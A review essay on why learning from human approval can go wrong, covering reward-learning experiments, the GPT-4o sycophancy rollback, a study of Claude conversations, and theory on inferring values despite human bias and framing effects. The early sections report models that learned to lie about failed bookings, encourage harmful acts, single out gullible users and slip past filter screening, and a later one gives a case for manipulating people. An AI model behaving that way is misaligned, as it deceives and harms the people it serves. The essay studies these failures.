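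The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and an algorithm then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
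|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking had worked, when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
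| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers because the original model rarely produced anything harmful outside the advice setting, and the algorithm could only reinforce what the model happened to produce. Versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

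The settings depend on different human weaknesses. The booking users lacked information, much like the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, and anyone in their place might have rated a false confirmation highly. In the advice setting, every user who took the harmful step enjoyed it, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. In the therapy setting, users rewarded a reply that felt good but would harm them later. Williams and colleagues expected many people in real therapy-like conversations to value difficult truths more than validation, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only some of these users were "gameable", their word for people who can be influenced by harmful means into giving positive feedback.

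Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. A simple example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement +1 and a warning −1, and all other users do the reverse. A model that warns everyone gets an average rating of 0.96, and one that encourages everyone gets −0.96. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it likes gets 1. Targeting raises the average by only 0.04 over warning everyone, so a developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice it, but every rating from the gameable users favours encouragement.

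The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with some background on the user, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. That made the task easier than it might be in practice, although Williams and colleagues found that targeting also emerged when the background did not mention gullibility, as long as the two groups differed in some way. They point out that paid evaluators offer some protection, because a model generally has no information about the particular evaluator who will judge an output and so can exploit only weaknesses that are common among evaluators. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about each of them.

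Standard tests did not detect most of this. Training on exploitable ratings often did not change scores on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), even when every user was gameable. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. These benchmarks average over general questions, so a model that misbehaves only with a certain kind of user will pass them.

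The remedies were also disappointing. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour declined little even when these made up 75 percent of the data. The model did better on the benchmarks, however, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the remedy worked.

They then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried screening with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and one variant used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather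 at their destination. Users would probably have discovered the lie when they tried to travel, but they might never recognise the discouragement as a way of hiding a failed booking.

In the booking and advice settings, the screening missed many of the subtler manipulations. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed. A filter that is highly reliable on ordinary conversations can therefore be insecure once training begins to favour whatever gets through it.

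Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and occasionally misread the situation to do so. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but acknowledge that written reasoning does not reliably reflect how a model arrives at its output. The written reasoning is therefore weak evidence about the model's intent. It is better evidence that reasoning before replying does not correct what training has reinforced, since the model almost never reasoned its way out of the harmful behaviour.

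The experiment shows what training does once some ratings are exploitable, but not whether real people give such ratings or how many do. The researchers explain that testing this directly would have meant deploying successive models to people in situations like these, which would have been expensive and raised obvious ethical problems. They regard the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, though in lower-stakes tasks. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

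### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

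OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In its first account, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

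This is close to what Williams and colleagues had warned about, though the behaviour was milder and much more visible, and OpenAI does not describe any targeting of particular users. The company did see cases in which memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory had this effect broadly. It said the ratings probably contributed to the change, along with other causes. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

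The failure of the checks is better documented. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This trial was very unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied on the same short-term approval that had helped to cause it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

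Wen and colleagues had expected that spot checks by developers might fail, because a persuasive model can fool developers too. Here the spot checkers were closer to the truth than the measurements were. A trained outsider may notice flattery more easily than a subtle error in an argument, particularly when someone else is being flattered.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before release, allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when user trials looked good, and invite some users to try new versions early. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it used, which assumes that people eventually recognise when a conversation served them badly.

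### How real users rated conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published a larger body of evidence on this point. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace the person's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the person to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person's values are or what they did next.

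To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. That is a lenient standard on such a short scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

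According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

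Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs did so most often through sycophancy and rarely through outright fabrication. In the worst cases, users described plots against them or a special spiritual identity, and Claude emphatically confirmed these claims over dozens of exchanges as the stories grew. In conversations about values, users asked who was right, and Claude called a partner or relative toxic or manipulative. In conversations about actions, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or family members, which users appeared to send unchanged. Users generally asked for these responses and seldom objected to them.

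To find out how people felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 further conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held within every subject area, so the difference does not arise only because users are happier with personal conversations than with technical ones.

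However, ratings fell well below average when a conversation contained signs that the person had accepted a judgement that was not their own or had acted against their values. Some people who had sent a message that Claude wrote came back to say that they regretted it instantly or that it had not sounded like them. Part of this drop follows from the method, since the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret, and people who regret an exchange will naturally rate it badly. The method does not explain the result for beliefs, where people who had apparently adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated the conversation above average.

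This is a serious problem for the idea of asking people to rate an answer only once they know its consequences. A person who sends a hurtful message soon sees the reply, but someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory may find further confirmation everywhere and keep approving of the conversation that convinced them.

The ratings have other limits. Users choose whether to give one, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that people give high ratings because they have a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgement. If so, part of what looks like human error would be a real preference, and a system that refused to make decisions for people would override it.

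Even so, the study makes the central assumption of Williams and colleagues more plausible, because at least some real users approve of replies that may harm them. Their figure of 2 percent also looks less arbitrary. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress or isolation, in about 2 percent of the December conversations, and disempowerment potential was more common in those conversations. The comparison is loose, because a distressed person is not necessarily easy to manipulate, and the study counted conversations while Williams and colleagues counted users. The study also gives no evidence that Claude had learned to single out vulnerable people, or that training on ratings caused the behaviour it recorded.

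Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most clearly from about June 2025. The rise was gradual, though it roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, and it also occurred within the riskiest subject areas. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal matters. As models improve, people also have fewer plain failures to complain about, which would raise the share of everything else in the sample. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but that reducing it further will not be enough because users themselves often hand decisions over to the model.

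The last experiment in the study tested whether a modern reward model would reinforce these replies. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited them, for instance by ending with a claim to confirm or a request to be told what to do. After a trial run with another model, they kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best from pools of different sizes. The share of disempowering replies among those selected stayed roughly constant as the pools grew. It should have risen if the reward model had favoured such replies, as users appeared to, because of the selection effect described in the previous section.

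That is a better outcome than the raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, and better than what Wen and colleagues found with reward models built from older human judgements, though the two studies measured different failures. Developers now commonly supplement human ratings with training data generated from written principles, which may account for some of the difference. But a constant share of disempowering replies also means the reward model did not correct the problem. It sometimes scored a disempowering reply higher than a better one in the same pool. The prompts were artificial, and another language model decided which replies counted as disempowering, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction in which this reward model pushes replies than of what happens in ordinary use.

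## Whether a better model of human psychology removes the problem

The learners described so far treated human approval as more or less accurate. A natural remedy is to give the learner a model of how people err. If it could predict the error in every rating, it could subtract that error to recover the true value.

In Casper and colleagues' example, evaluators choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 10. They notice the second action's value only 40 percent of the time, and otherwise they choose the first. A learner with the right model of how evaluators respond can infer that they prefer the second action, because if they preferred the first, they would choose it every time. But even this learner can't tell whether the second action is worth 2 or 10, because evaluators would make the same choices in either case.

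### What the right response model can recover

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for false beliefs and for inconsistency over time. Its data come from a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way makes plans and later abandons them. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 in 31 days looks better than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), but $100 today looks better than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55).

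Suppose a doughnut gives Alice 10 units of pleasure and, one step later, 8 units of regret, while a meal at a vegetarian café gives her 6 units of pleasure. She starts 5 steps from the doughnut shop and 8 from the café. The café looks slightly better to her (0.67 against 0.52), so she sets out for it. Four steps later she is one step from the doughnut shop, which now looks about twice as good as the café (2.33 against 1.20), and she goes in.

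A learner that assumes rational choice will conclude that Alice likes doughnuts best, and it can explain her indirect route only as random error. Evans and colleagues' learner considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and ability to foresee their own temptations, and weights each by how likely they would be to take Alice's route. It infers that Alice either behaves very erratically or prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. She cannot prefer the café by much, it infers, or she would have resisted.

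In another test, a person ate twice at a doughnut chain and once at the café, which they reached by a detour that avoided a doughnut shop. The learner put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59 percent, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent favoured the café. Both figures are close to 50 percent, so they show only that neither the learner nor the human judges simply counted visits.

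When Evans and colleagues stopped assuming that the walker had accurate beliefs, more explanations became possible. The walker might have taken a long route past a closed noodle shop to avoid doughnuts, or might not have known that the shop was closed. The learner and the human judges agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation. But the judges' opinions were also the standard of success, and Evans and colleagues call for a better one. Although people are probably good at explaining how a stranger chose lunch, they would be poor judges of an error that they make themselves without noticing.

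A known bias can even make choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

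### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Evans and colleagues had decided in advance which errors were possible. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner could work out both the values and the errors from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

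Consider someone who always takes cake when offered cake or fruit. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Anti-rational, dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the values are |

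Further observations do not help. If the person passes up cake for chocolate, the first account gives chocolate a value of 2, the second gives it −2, and both again fit the behaviour. Yet a system that plans this person's meals should serve cake if the first account is right and keep it away from them if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the observed behaviour.

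When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The rational and anti-rational accounts differ by little more than two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The indifferent account needs a program for the person's behaviour plus a statement that the person wants nothing. Any account that reproduces the behaviour must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself, so none can be much shorter than the indifferent one. An account in which people want exactly what they do at every moment, and are therefore never wrong, is about as short.

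The account that most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify the errors. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account must include such effects and their sizes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable account is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right account is a single symbol.

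People nevertheless interpret one another all the time, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a sensible choice. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but a designer can build them in. For example, assuming that people usually choose what they want would rule out the anti-rational cake eater.

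The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle than it first seems, but the cases that matter most for insecure abilities are harder than the cake example. The Claude users who approved of replies that made decisions for them may have made a mistake, or they may really have wanted to defer. A fairly sensible person could do either, so we can't tell which explanation is right by assuming that people are generally sensible.

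Asking people which of their choices were mistakes helps only partly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. In an experiment on a paradox about risky choices, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

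Examining how a person reaches a decision may provide more evidence of what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. An observer could distinguish them by seeing whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner, but would first have to know which of her mental states represented the cards.

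### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well such assumptions work in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time. Half of the 12 kinds also chose with some randomness. A learner observed their behaviour, inferred what they wanted, and planned its own actions to achieve those goals. The researchers scored it by the share of the maximum possible reward it earned.

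Most of the methods used a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. In two, the researchers first trained the network on a fixed assumption, either perfect rationality or noisy rationality, which means choosing better actions more often. Another method learned the demonstrator's planning from 7,000 tasks with known goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. Two more learned planning and goals together, one starting with a network that imitated a perfect planner and the other without that assumption. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact planning calculation that assumed near-perfect choices.

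| Method | Reward earned, average over all demonstrators | Reward earned, perfect planner | Perfect planner's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn planning from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
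| Exact calculation | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning people's errors worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the learner was given known goals or started by assuming that people are nearly rational. Without either, it earned almost no reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

The last column shows that the learner with no starting assumption was the best at predicting a perfect planner's moves on new grids, although it had got the goals completely wrong. The exact calculation was the best at finding the goals but the worst at predicting moves. Shah and colleagues point out that individual moves are hard to predict because several are often equally good. Even so, developers who judged these learners by their predictions would have chosen the one that got the goals wrong.

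The exact calculation also did well with the biased demonstrators who did not choose randomly, earning 87.5 to 98.9 percent of the reward. With a demonstrator who planned well but erred randomly, it earned 8.7 percent. The biases probably did little harm because the task was forgiving. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, however odd the route. Someone who approves of a persuasive falsehood does not reveal the correct answer in this way.

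Shah and colleagues tested no real people. They also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They call this a very strong assumption because people may have different habits for different tasks. They conclude that learners will need both some built-in knowledge of human biases and the ability to learn from data.

### What happens when the response model is slightly wrong

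Built-in knowledge of human psychology can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. A learner built to account only for impatience might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

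Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* how accurate a response model has to be. They measured its error by the KL divergence between the choice probabilities it assumes and a person's real ones. They first showed that, where actions vary continuously, a response model can be arbitrarily close to the real person in every situation and still lead to a squared error in the inferred values that exceeds half of the largest error possible. The proof constructs a person whose choices depart from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. They consider such a coincidence unlikely.

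Their second result is more hopeful. It requires, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate should not make them switch. Under a precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the response model,

where c measures how sharply choices respond to values. With an average divergence of 0.01 and c = 0.5, the bound is 0.04. With c = 0.01 it is 2, which may be too loose to be useful. The guarantee is therefore weakest for values that hardly affect the choices people make. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate the condition, but many natural biases satisfy it. In experiments with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including one with real human players, small errors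 in the response model did not produce large errors in the inferred values.

This is good evidence that a better model of human psychology makes value inference more reliable, but it does not show that the inference is secure. The bound averages over the situations people encountered, so a response model can be badly wrong about rare situations with almost no effect on the bound. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that some environments magnify small errors in the inferred values, so they could not bound how badly a system might perform without knowing where it will act.

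Selection makes this gap more serious, because a system that maximises a corrected score favours whatever errors the correction missed. Suppose again that 1 output in 1,000 is bad but gets more approval than any good one, and that a response model catches 99 percent of the bad ones. Then 1 in 100,000 outputs is still bad and uncaught. The chance that the best-rated of 1,000 outputs is bad falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent, but it returns to 63 percent when the system selects from 100,000 outputs.

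### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Evaluators' errors about what happened may be easier to correct than their other errors. The evaluator who praised the robot hand wanted the right thing but mistakenly thought the hand had grasped the object. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such praise as feedback on what the evaluator believed had happened. A learner that can identify this belief can infer that grasping is good and reward actual grasping from then on.

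Lang and Forré use beliefs about features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw, instead of the beliefs about whole sequences of events used in the CUDA example. Each feature has a value to the evaluator. The true worth of an outcome is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, weighted by how strongly they believe each feature is present. The learner knows the beliefs and the ratings, and solves for the values.

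In the main example, an evaluator rates samples of code and misses a security flaw in one that works. If the evaluator notices no flaws in the other samples either, the ratings don't depend on how they value security flaws. The ratings are then equally consistent with an evaluator who hates such flaws and one who likes them, so a learner could end up rewarding security flaws.

The remedy is to add a sample in which the evaluator does notice a flaw. If working code is worth 5 points and the evaluator rates this new sample −3, a security flaw must be worth −8. The learner can now correct the rating of the first sample from 5 to −3, although the evaluator still hasn't noticed anything wrong with it. A learner that wrongly assumed the evaluator had seen both flaws would have conflicting ratings of 5 and −3 for equally flawed code. If it averaged them, it would value the flaw at only −4, and working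 code with a security flaw would still earn 1 point.

More generally, a learner can recover the values if every possible outcome's features are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believed were present in the things they rated. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, ratings of four stories reveal how much a child likes rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scary scenes and moral lessons. Prior knowledge can replace some ratings, so three stories are enough if the learner already knows that a child who likes scary scenes dislikes moral lessons to the same degree.

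This result shows that a model of the evaluator's beliefs can correct for an evaluator who misses a flaw in one place but catches it in another. It can't teach the learner to dislike a flaw that evaluators never recognise, unless the learner already knows how the flaw's value relates to that of other features. The learner must also be able to detect the flaws that the evaluator misses, and know which ones those are. Lang and Forré relax the second requirement by proving that an approximate belief model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. These results are theoretical and assume that evaluators add up the values of features without error.

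### Language models as stand-ins for evaluators

Nobody can write down everything that an evaluator notices and overlooks, so Lang and Forré suggest using language models. A capable model would process the full record of what a system did, and the model's internal activations would represent the true features. A second model would stand in for the evaluator, with activations that represent what the evaluator believes. Developers would fit a linear formula that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the second model's activations, then apply that formula to the first model's activations.

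The approach works only if the second model makes the same mistakes as the evaluator. Lang and Forré offer three ways to build such a model. If the evaluator's only handicap is missing information, as with a hidden error log, developers can use the capable model and show it only what the evaluator saw. This is the most convincing of the three, because the model does not have to imitate human thought. For other errors, developers could instruct or train the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version in the hope that it has similar blind spots.

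Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. A language model can write like specific people, but they consider it unclear whether its internal activations change to match. They cite research in which a model's activations sometimes indicated whether a statement was true even when its output was false. A model told to overlook a flaw might likewise still represent it. They also cite a more encouraging result, in which a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments developed activations that helped to predict human brain activity during the same tasks. An earlier version of a model may also be a poor substitute, because a machine that is weaker overall may not have the same weaknesses as people.

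A response model is more likely to overestimate people than to underestimate them. If the stand-in notices a security flaw that the evaluator missed, the learner will infer that the evaluator saw the flaw and approved of the code anyway, and so will mistake an oversight for a preference. This mistake reduced the flaw's value from −8 to −4 in the example above.

Stand-ins may also be too much alike. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a range of models established questionnaires from fields such as psychology, economics and game theory. The models were more inclined to cooperate than people are, and a society of them was more homogeneous than human society. The benchmark tested models' own answers, which may differ from their predictions of people's answers. But if those predictions vary as little as the models' own answers do, a stand-in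 will represent a typical evaluator and miss unusual ones. A model of the typical user would not reveal a chatbot that exploits only a vulnerable 2 percent of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether knowing people's errors also helps to cause them

An accurate model of how people respond shows which inputs make them fail, and this is information an attacker would want. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against such a model. A system that learns to maximise approval could use one the same way.

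Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a system that tries to serve a person's values can have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 10 by their real values. The system could instead manipulate them into wanting something very easy to supply. Satisfying this new want would be worth 100 if it counted as what they really wanted, and 9.5 by their original values. If the system assigns a 1 percent probability to the new want being real, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than the 10 from leaving the person alone.

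A system that is certain of a person's values may still gain by taking control, because a person who chooses imperfectly will not satisfy those values as well as the system could. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination. People who care about making their own decisions would lose something this calculation leaves out, and to account for that loss, a learner would have to know that they care.

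One reply to the dual-use worry is that knowing a weakness does no harm by itself, because the system's objective determines how it uses the knowledge. The two adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, one selfish and one fair, support this. A system that can predict when an evaluator will misjudge depth could show them a second camera angle. The reply is convincing when developers set the objective independently of the response model. But a value-learner derives its objective from that model. If the model represents a weakness for flattery as a wish to be flattered, the system will flatter people to serve them, and better predictions of when flattery works will make the flattery more effective.

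## What makes a question to a person careful

A response model corrects answers after people have given them, so it can't recover information the answers never contained, such as the value of a security flaw that no evaluator noticed. A system that chooses its own questions can also ask about something else, ask someone else, or wait until the person knows more.

"Careful" is a vague word, but most of what it should mean comes down to requirements that a developer can check:

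| Requirement | How a developer could check it |
|---|---|
| The person can answer the question | Ask it about cases with known answers, under the same time limits |
| The answer would change what the system does | Compare the system's plans after each possible answer |
| The wording does not decide the answer | Ask in different but equivalent words and compare the replies |
| The system weighs the answer as evidence | Compare how confident the system becomes with how often such answers are right |

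Many of the questions described so far fail at the top of this table. Wen and colleagues' readers, for example, had too little time to answer well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on the human side of AI training, lists other reasons people answer wrongly. They have biases, they may lack specialist knowledge, and some questions need more thought than anyone has time for.

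The right answer can also depend on a community's customs, in which case small changes to the question matter. Suppose a researcher wants to know what counts as fair in a trust game like the one Dezfouli and colleagues used. Asking earlier players how much the recipient *should* return may reveal the local norm, but asking how much most recipients *do* return will not.

### When the wording decides the answer

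In the best-known demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme.

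Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 percent chose the gamble and only 22 percent chose the certain programme.

Later studies found the same reversal, though a smaller one. *Online panels in social science research* repeated the problem with people recruited through the online services Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports a much larger test, from a spring 2020 survey about the COVID-19 pandemic.

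| Participants | Chose certainty, "saved" wording | Chose certainty, "die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 33 points |
| Prime Panels, after a screening test | 63.7% | 37.1% | 27 points |
| Pandemic survey | 66.2% | 36.5% | 30 points |

About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk participants had seen the problem before, but this did not detectably change the effect. The effect does vary between countries, and in the pandemic survey it was 41 points in Australia and 19 in the Czech Republic.

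Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed the answers of 88,181 people in that survey. They found a somewhat larger effect than an earlier project that had tested 6,344 people in 36 samples. People who reported more stress or more worry about the virus were more affected by the wording. This is only a correlation, and the participants had volunteered through social media. But it suggests that wording may affect answers more when the subject is frightening, which is when a system most needs to learn what people want.

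Each person in these studies saw only one wording, so the percentages do not show who would have switched, but they do set a minimum for how many would have. If 66.2 percent choose certainty under one wording and 36.5 percent under the other, and the two groups are otherwise alike, at least 29.7 percent of people would choose certainty only when they read about lives saved. That is 45 percent of those who chose certainty under that wording. A learner that used only the "saved" version would conclude that most people prefer certainty, however many people it asked.

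Psychologists disagree about whether people who switch are making a mistake. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, finds that the effect persists across many versions of the task but argues that it does not simply show irrationality. According to Rachev and colleagues, some researchers think the two wordings lead people to infer different facts. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, while "400 people will die" sounds final. If so, people are sensibly answering two different questions, and a learner is wrong to treat them as the same.

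Kühberger also points out that most of these studies do not let people say they are indifferent. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so many participants may have little or no preference, but a forced choice makes them appear to have a definite one. The disease problem is a limited guide to other questions because it was designed to be finely balanced, and wording should matter less to someone who strongly prefers one option.

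Whichever side is right, a learner can put the question both ways, to different people or to the same person at different times, and count only the agreement between the answers as a settled preference. Where the answers conflict, it is better to find out what each person took the question to mean than to average the answers, which would produce a number that nobody holds. Comparing the answers can show that wording matters, but not whether asking has changed what the person wants.

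A developer can't rely on a textbook list of biases when designing questions, because people may not have every bias on it, and a question designed to avoid a bias they don't have may be worse than a plain one. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* re-ran several related problems from the same research tradition. It confirmed that people avoid risk more with gains than with losses (84 percent against 56 percent), but it did not confirm another famous result, that people are more willing to make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one. Only 11 and 7 percent were willing to make the trip, a difference that could easily be chance.

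### How much an answer can teach

Whether a person can answer, and whether the answer would tell the system anything new, can be combined in a single measure. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had robots choose questions by their expected information gain, which they write in a form equivalent to

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | what the person wants).

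H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each answer. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. H(answer) measures how unsure the system is about what the person will answer. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew what the person wanted. Some uncertainty can remain because people sometimes answer wrongly. A good question is therefore one whose answer the system cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

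Suppose an assistant has to write a summary that may be short or long, and plain or technical. It considers the four combinations equally likely. It could ask whether the user wants a short or a long summary, a question users answer correctly 95 percent of the time. Or it could show four sample summaries and ask which is best. Users find this harder to judge, so they pick the right one only 60 percent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other three.

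| | "Short or long?" | "Which of these four?" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Uncertainty left if the user's wish were known | 0.29 bits | 1.60 bits |
| Information gain | 0.71 bits | 0.40 bits |
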